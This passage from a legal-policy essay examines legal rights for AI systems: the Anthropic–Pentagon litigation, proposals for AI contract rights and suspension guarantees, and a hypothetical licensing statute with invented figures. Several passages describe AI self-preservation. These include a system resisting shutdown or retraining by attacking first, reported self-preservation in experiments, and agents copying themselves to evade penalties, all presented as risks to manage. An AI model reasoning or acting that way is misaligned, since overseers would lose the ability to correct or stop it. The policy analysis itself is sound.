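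Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how such a case proceeds. The company let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic publicly refused the day before the deadline. On the 27th, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it.

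In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. The judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But, applying what is essentially the *Mt. Healthy* test, she found that the government had imposed the wider penalties because of the company's public criticism and had not shown that it would have done the same without it.

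She also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. Losing both its reputation and its right to compete for federal work was enough to count as a loss of liberty, so she did not need to decide whether the company had a property interest in its contracts. A chance to respond might have made a difference, because the Pentagon's memo assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, while the company's undisputed evidence was that it cannot access or alter a model once the military has deployed it.

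Anthropic lost in a second court, a federal appeals court in Washington, where it had challenged a designation under a different statute. The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably do so.

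Before these rulings, Quartz suggested that the dispute depended on what kind of thing an AI model is. The California judge decided the case on the company's rights and treated Claude throughout as its product, so she did not have to answer that question.

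## A conditional AI licence put through the tests

Anthropic could go to court over Claude because the company had its own rights. A legislature could instead give an AI system its own legal standing, and the idea has some political support. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations", according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). Anyone drafting such a law would have to decide how secure that standing should be.

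### Promises an AI system could believe

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers a future system that is as capable as a person and has somewhat different goals from its owner. Under present law the system is property, so the owner has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it once a better one is available. The system then has reason to resist, and each side has reason to attack first.

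They model this with invented payoffs. If people and the system leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 rather than 3,000. Legal penalties would not deter the system, because it already expects people to shut it down.

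Salib and Goldstein doubt that a capable system would trust the seemingly obvious remedy, a right not to be deleted. The right would burden people and bring them little benefit, so the system would expect them to withdraw it later. The right might also be too small to change what the system does. Suppose people put the system to work, and the right gives it a share of their gains. The system needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and people want to keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if the total gain is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999.

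Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. It would take more exchanges if they cared less about distant gains. A court can easily enforce a small contract to supply computing power. A single large contract not to fight would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

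On this view, a legislature could repeal the contract rights but has an incentive to keep them, because it would otherwise lose the trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. The incentive does less to protect a single unpopular holder. Congress lost almost nothing by stopping Ephram Nestor's pension, and a regulator that wrongly shuts down one agent keeps the trade of all the others. Salib and Goldstein concede that the incentive also disappears if people have nothing left to sell, or if AI systems run short of something that people need to live, such as energy.

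Alexander and Simon propose a firmer guarantee for any system that meets their criteria for natural personhood. The system would have a right to continue existing, but the government could suspend it as long as its weights and current state were saved. They argue that a system would resist suspension less if it could count on a review and a possible restart. Salib and Goldstein's doubts about credibility apply less to this guarantee, since storing a system costs people much less than letting it run.

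### Adjustable and partial rights

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that standing is meant to solve, and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community puts together for a purpose. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when they cannot reach its owner. Similarly, an AI agent that outlived its owner could hold a registered title to do business, which a court could take away if the agent caused harm. The agent would not need a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

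This is a practical way to deal with ownerless agents, but it leaves the holder with little security, much like Holmes's policeman. If a right is in the bundle only because it is useful, the community can remove it when it stops being useful.

In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers how to treat AI systems that might or might not be persons. One option is to give a system rights in proportion to the probability that it deserves them. If that probability were 15 per cent, a rescuer would save seven such systems before one human, but one human before six systems. But nobody could justify a precise percentage, and the law would need rules for fractions of a vote or of a property right.

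Schwitzgebel thinks "patchy" rights would work better. A system might have full protection against destruction but no vote and no right to copy itself, and officials could pause it more easily than they can detain a human, as long as they followed a set process. If the system was a person, it would still be a second-class one, so he would prefer that nobody build such systems unless truly necessary.

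### The case against any rights

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian that frontier models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* replies that the law routinely restricts people's rights, and even jails people, if it follows a fair process. This is a good answer to the claim that rights would forbid shutdown altogether, but a weaker one to the fear that lawsuits would delay it. Brakel expects that AI systems able to sue would challenge even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content, and might sometimes win.

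Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries more about what people will come to believe. Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’*, describes his warning about systems that only seem conscious. In an essay passage that Willison reproduces, Suleyman predicts that the illusion will lead people to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to build AI "for people; not to be a digital person". This is a reason to be careful about rights based on suffering. But corporations own property although nobody thinks they have feelings, and the warning has less force against Salib and Goldstein's contract rights, which depend only on how a system behaves.

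The physicist Max Tegmark has said that granting robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears highly successful corporations with no human behind them that lobby politicians and sue people. Brakel quotes both men and also shares Kalantry's worry that companies would use AI persons to avoid liability. In a June 2026 poll he cites, 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

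Keeping the developer liable would answer Brakel's worry about liability. He also asks whether taking money from an AI system would affect it as a fine affects a person, which is harder to settle. Salib and Goldstein think that a system with property has something to lose, a view that also appears in AI Frontiers, but this is true only if the system plans far enough ahead to care about losing it.

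### An invented statute

The statute below is invented, and so are all the figures used with it. Suppose Congress passes a Registered Agents Act with five sections:

1. The regulator shall register any AI agent that passes its safety tests.
2. A registered agent may hold an account and make contracts in its own name.
3. The regulator shall keep a copy of the weights of every registered agent.
4. An agent shall remain registered while it (a) accepts monitoring, (b) accepts suspension whenever the monitoring system raises a safety flag, and (c) does not criticise the regulator.
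5. The regulator may cancel the registration of an agent that breaks any of these conditions.

Assume for now that courts treat a registered agent as a "person" with rights to due process, free speech and protection against unreasonable searches, although no court has held this.

The Act gives a holder much of what *Roth* requires. An agent that passes the tests has a claim to registration, and under section 4 it stays registered while it meets three conditions. Section 5 is weaker. Like the ordinance in Bishop's case, it lacks the word "only", so the regulator could argue that it may also cancel a registration for reasons the section doesn't list. Section 4 makes that reading difficult, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "only" to section 5.

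Section 3 has a more serious gap, which is that it doesn't require the regulator to keep an agent's memory. Thousands of agents may run on the same weights, and they differ largely in their stored memory and the record of their dealings. A regulator that kept the weights and deleted the memory would comply with the Act but could not bring back the same agent. Section 3 also covers only registered agents. An agent that loses its registration is no longer protected by the archive, so breaking even a minor condition could lead to its deletion.

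The Act has no provision on the money in an agent's account. Registration and the money are separate kinds of property, and an agent that loses its licence to trade should not automatically lose what it has already earned. A drafter who wants forfeiture should provide for it explicitly and specify who gets the money.

### Two hundred flags

Suppose the monitoring system raises 200 flags a year, and 50 of them are against harmless agents. Each hearing takes ten days to arrange. Hearings clear half of the harmless agents and never clear a dangerous one.

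If the regulator must hold the hearing before it suspends anyone, 25 harmless agents avoid suspension, but the 150 dangerous agents run for ten more days, or 1,500 agent-days. The regulator could instead suspend every flagged agent at once and hold the same hearing on the tenth day. The hearing would still clear the same 25 agents, but all 50 harmless agents would already have lost ten days, or 500 agent-days.

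| | Hearing first | Suspension first, hearing on day ten |
|---|---|---|
| Days that dangerous agents run after a flag | 1,500 | 0 |
| Days that harmless agents lose before the hearing | 0 | 500 |
| Harmless agents suspended after the hearing | 25 | 25 |

Suspending first is therefore better unless a harmless agent's lost day does more than three times as much harm as a dangerous agent's day of activity. If a lost day costs $2,000 in missed work, the 500 lost days cost $1 million. Suspending first is worthwhile if a dangerous agent does more than about $667 of harm a day on average.

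Under *Mathews*, a court weighs these considerations, and the result depends on the type of flag. An agent that seems to be breaking into a hospital's computers could easily do far more than $667 of harm in a day, but one that seems to be overcharging customers by a few dollars might not. The regulator could hear the second case before acting.

Suspending first also takes away the regulator's reason to hurry. When the hearing has to come first, delay leaves dangerous agents running, and the public will blame the regulator if one does damage. Once every flagged agent is suspended, delay hurts only the harmless agents and their customers. If the hearing took sixty days to arrange instead of ten, the 50 harmless agents would lose 3,000 agent-days instead of 500. The Act should therefore set a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Automatic release would be reckless because three-quarters of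 the flags are correct, but the regulator could compensate any agent the hearing clears for each day of delay.

The 25 harmless agents that lose the first hearing need another chance. Alexander and Simon would have the government regularly review each suspension and justify continuing it. They suggest that officials might have to check whether newer techniques could correct the fault. If each review freed half of the harmless agents still suspended, about three of the 25 would remain suspended after three reviews. Alexander and Simon point out that without reviews, a temporary suspension could become permanent and amount to deletion.

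A suspended agent cannot speak for itself. Alexander and Simon suggest that each AI person name a representative in advance, or take part from a secure virtual environment if that is safe. The representative would need to see the logs and the reasons for the flag. If the representative saw only a monitoring system's risk score, the agent would be no better placed than Dorothy Bailey, who could not question the informants against her. With full logs, a written procedure might often be enough, as it was for George Eldridge, whose case relied on medical reports.

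Confirming a flag should not settle the penalty, just as a proven violation in *Morrissey* did not settle whether a parolee went back to prison. An agent that made one unauthorised payment may need a spending limit or retraining, and the regulator could arrange either without cancelling its registration.

### Three conditions

Monitoring would probably survive a challenge. New York's interest in checking on a child justified visits to Barbara James's home, and preventing dangerous conduct is at least as strong a reason. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems because a system could use them to secretly build up its capabilities. They also think conflict becomes more likely when neither side can judge the other's strength.

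But the Act does not specify what the regulator may monitor. Records of payments and of the software tools an agent uses are closely connected to the risk. Reading every message between the agent and its customers would go much further and expose the customers, who never agreed to the Act's conditions. The Act should list the records the regulator may inspect and limit what it may do with them.

The suspension condition is lawful if it only lets the regulator act before a hearing, but not if "accepts suspension" means that the agent gives up the hearing. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of bargain in *Loudermill*. The agent's acceptance also adds very little, because the regulator doesn't need consent if the danger justifies suspension.

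The ban on criticism would fail. Congress could not order a person not to criticise a regulator, and the ban has nothing to do with holding an account or making contracts. The penalty is also severe, since an agent could lose its livelihood and its stored copy for one critical sentence. The ban would hide mistakes too, because the regulator wrongly suspends 50 agents each year, and other agents that noticed a pattern could not mention it in public.

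Brakel offers the best argument for some limit on what agents publish. An AI system can produce speech with almost no effort, so a few operators could flood public debate with millions of messages. This risk would support limiting the number of automated messages or requiring agents to identify themselves, provided the rule applied equally to praise and criticism, but not a ban that protects only the regulator.

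Removing the ban from the Act would not end the danger of retaliation. Suppose an agent criticises the regulator on Monday, the monitoring system flags the agent on Tuesday, and the regulator then suspends it. Under *Mt. Healthy*, once the agent showed that its criticism was a motivating factor, the regulator would have to prove that it would have suspended the agent anyway. This would be easy to prove if flags followed a written threshold, but much harder if staff could raise them at their own discretion.

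### If Congress changes its mind

Congress could repeal the Act even if every agent had met every condition. *Flemming* shows how little prevents a legislature from changing a benefit it created. Like Nestor, registered agents would be unable to oppose such a change by voting.

If the Act were repealed, money already in the accounts would be ordinary property, and the government might owe compensation for taking it. Customers would also be left with half-finished contracts. The Act needs a winding-up rule for both.

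What happened to the stored weights would depend on whether the Act had created the agent's personhood or only recognised it. If the Act had only recognised it, closing the registry would not by itself justify deleting the agent.

Salib and Goldstein expect that people would quickly unite to override early AI rights if AI systems did something frightening, so they do not think these rights would trap people. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a grant could never be undone. It also means that AI agents could not rely on the statute alone, and would have to judge whether people still had a good reason to keep it.

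### Without the assumption

If the courts do not treat a registered agent as a person, it has no constitutional rights, but it can have statutory ones. The regulator would still have to follow the Act. Congress could let an agent's representative sue, and a court could then order the regulator to restore an agent that had met every condition.

The agent would get only the procedure Congress chose to give it. Rehnquist's "bitter with the sweet" argument, which the Court rejected for human employees, would describe an AI agent's position fairly accurately.

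The ban on criticism would not burden any right of the agent's. A user who had asked the agent to write the criticism could still object that the ban restricted his speech. The developer might make the same objection about its own speech, if it could overcome the 2020 ruling on foreign affiliates. If the agent had written the criticism without being asked, it might be hard to find anyone whose speech the ban restricted.

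Much of the remaining protection would belong to humans and companies. A customer who had paid $5,000 in advance would have a claim to the money or the work. If the developer owned the weights, it could still object if the government tried to destroy them. An account in a human trustee's name would be safer than one in the agent's, because the trustee is clearly a person and could go to court.

### Where the human comparison holds and fails

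The agent would depend on its grantor more completely than any holder in the older cases. James stood to lose her only income, but she could look for work, and she did sue. The regulator would control the agent's account, its right to make contracts and the stored copy from which it could run again. The regulator could also switch off the agent, the only party with a complaint. Reich's fear that few people will defy an official who controls their income applies even more strongly here.

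Schwitzgebel thinks that a person who owns nothing depends on the goodwill of others, and that this could turn into slavery in practice. But unlimited property could give an AI system enormous power, so he suggests capping its income and wealth. The account in section 2 would make an agent less dependent only if the regulator could not freeze the account at will.

Consent means much less for an AI system than for a human. The welfare office did not create James's wish to keep caseworkers out of her home, whereas a developer shapes what an agent prefers, and the regulator could require particular training before registering an agent. If an agent had been trained to welcome monitoring, its acceptance would not show that the terms were fair.

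A regulator could also use training requirements instead of licence conditions. If developers had to train agents never to criticise the regulator, no agent would lose its registration for criticising it. The rules on unconstitutional conditions would then not apply, because nobody would be choosing between a benefit and a right. A developer could still challenge the training requirement as a restriction on its own speech. Anyone who wants to protect criticism by AI agents therefore has to look at training rules as well as licence terms.

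Copying an AI agent makes it unclear who holds the licence. A suspended agent might copy itself and register again, whereas a dismissed policeman cannot return as a new person. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a failed company that reopens under another name to escape its debts. They consider recording which agent created which, and putting new agents from a penalised operator on probation.

Copying also affects how many hearings the regulator needs. It would need many separate hearings if the 200 flags concerned unrelated agents, but a single hearing might decide almost all of them if they concerned copies of one agent doing the same thing. A single mistake would then suspend 200 harmless agents.

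Suspension is probably easier on an AI system than jail is on a human. Morrissey would never get back the time he spent in a county jail, whereas Alexander and Simon compare a suspended system to someone in dreamless sleep, except that a sleeper still ages. This supports suspending a system before a hearing. But suspension still harms customers who need work done by a deadline, and an agent that returns after a year may have lost its customers. A regulator that thinks suspension is harmless may also be less careful with its flags.

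The possible harm is also larger, because a capable agent could attack thousands of computer systems at once, while a parolee who commits a new crime can usually hurt only a limited number of people. That is a good reason to give the government's interest more weight than it had in the welfare and parole cases, but only for agents with such abilities, not for one that can only book hotel rooms.

### The drafting choices

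- *Promise registration, or leave it to the regulator.* A promise lets customers sign long contracts and gives the agent something to lose by misbehaving. Discretion suits a technology whose risks are hard to estimate. Congress could let the regulator reject an agent freely during its first year and require stated grounds after that.
- *List the forbidden conduct, or require good conduct generally.* Developers can train an agent to follow a list, and a reviewer can check whether the agent kept to it. A general clause would also catch dangerous behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The regulator could suspend an agent under the general clause but cancel its registration only for something on the list.
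- *Suspend first, or hear first.* The invented figures favour immediate suspension wherever a dangerous agent could do serious damage within ten days. A prior hearing is better for late reports and small disputes over money, where waiting costs little.
- *Store every agent, or only those in good standing.* Storing every agent, with its memory, makes mistakes reversible and gives an agent less reason to resist suspension. The argument against it is security, because someone could steal and run a dangerous system. Congress could require stricter security for those copies instead of deleting them.
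- *Register each agent, or each model.* Separate registration lets the regulator punish one agent without stopping thousands of others. Registering the model makes it harder for an agent to escape a penalty by copying itself, and is more sensible when the fault lies in the weights.
- *Make the agent pay for harm, or its developer.* Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents might have to hold capital or insurance against the damage they cause, which would help victims when nobody can find an owner. Where there is a developer, keeping it liable as well answers Brakel's objection that companies would use AI entities as shields.
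- *Allow immediate repeal, or require notice.* Congress may need to act quickly if the whole scheme proves dangerous. A year's notice would let agents and customers finish their contracts and would make the original promise easier to believe. Because the regulator can suspend a dangerous agent within minutes, Congress can afford to give the notice.
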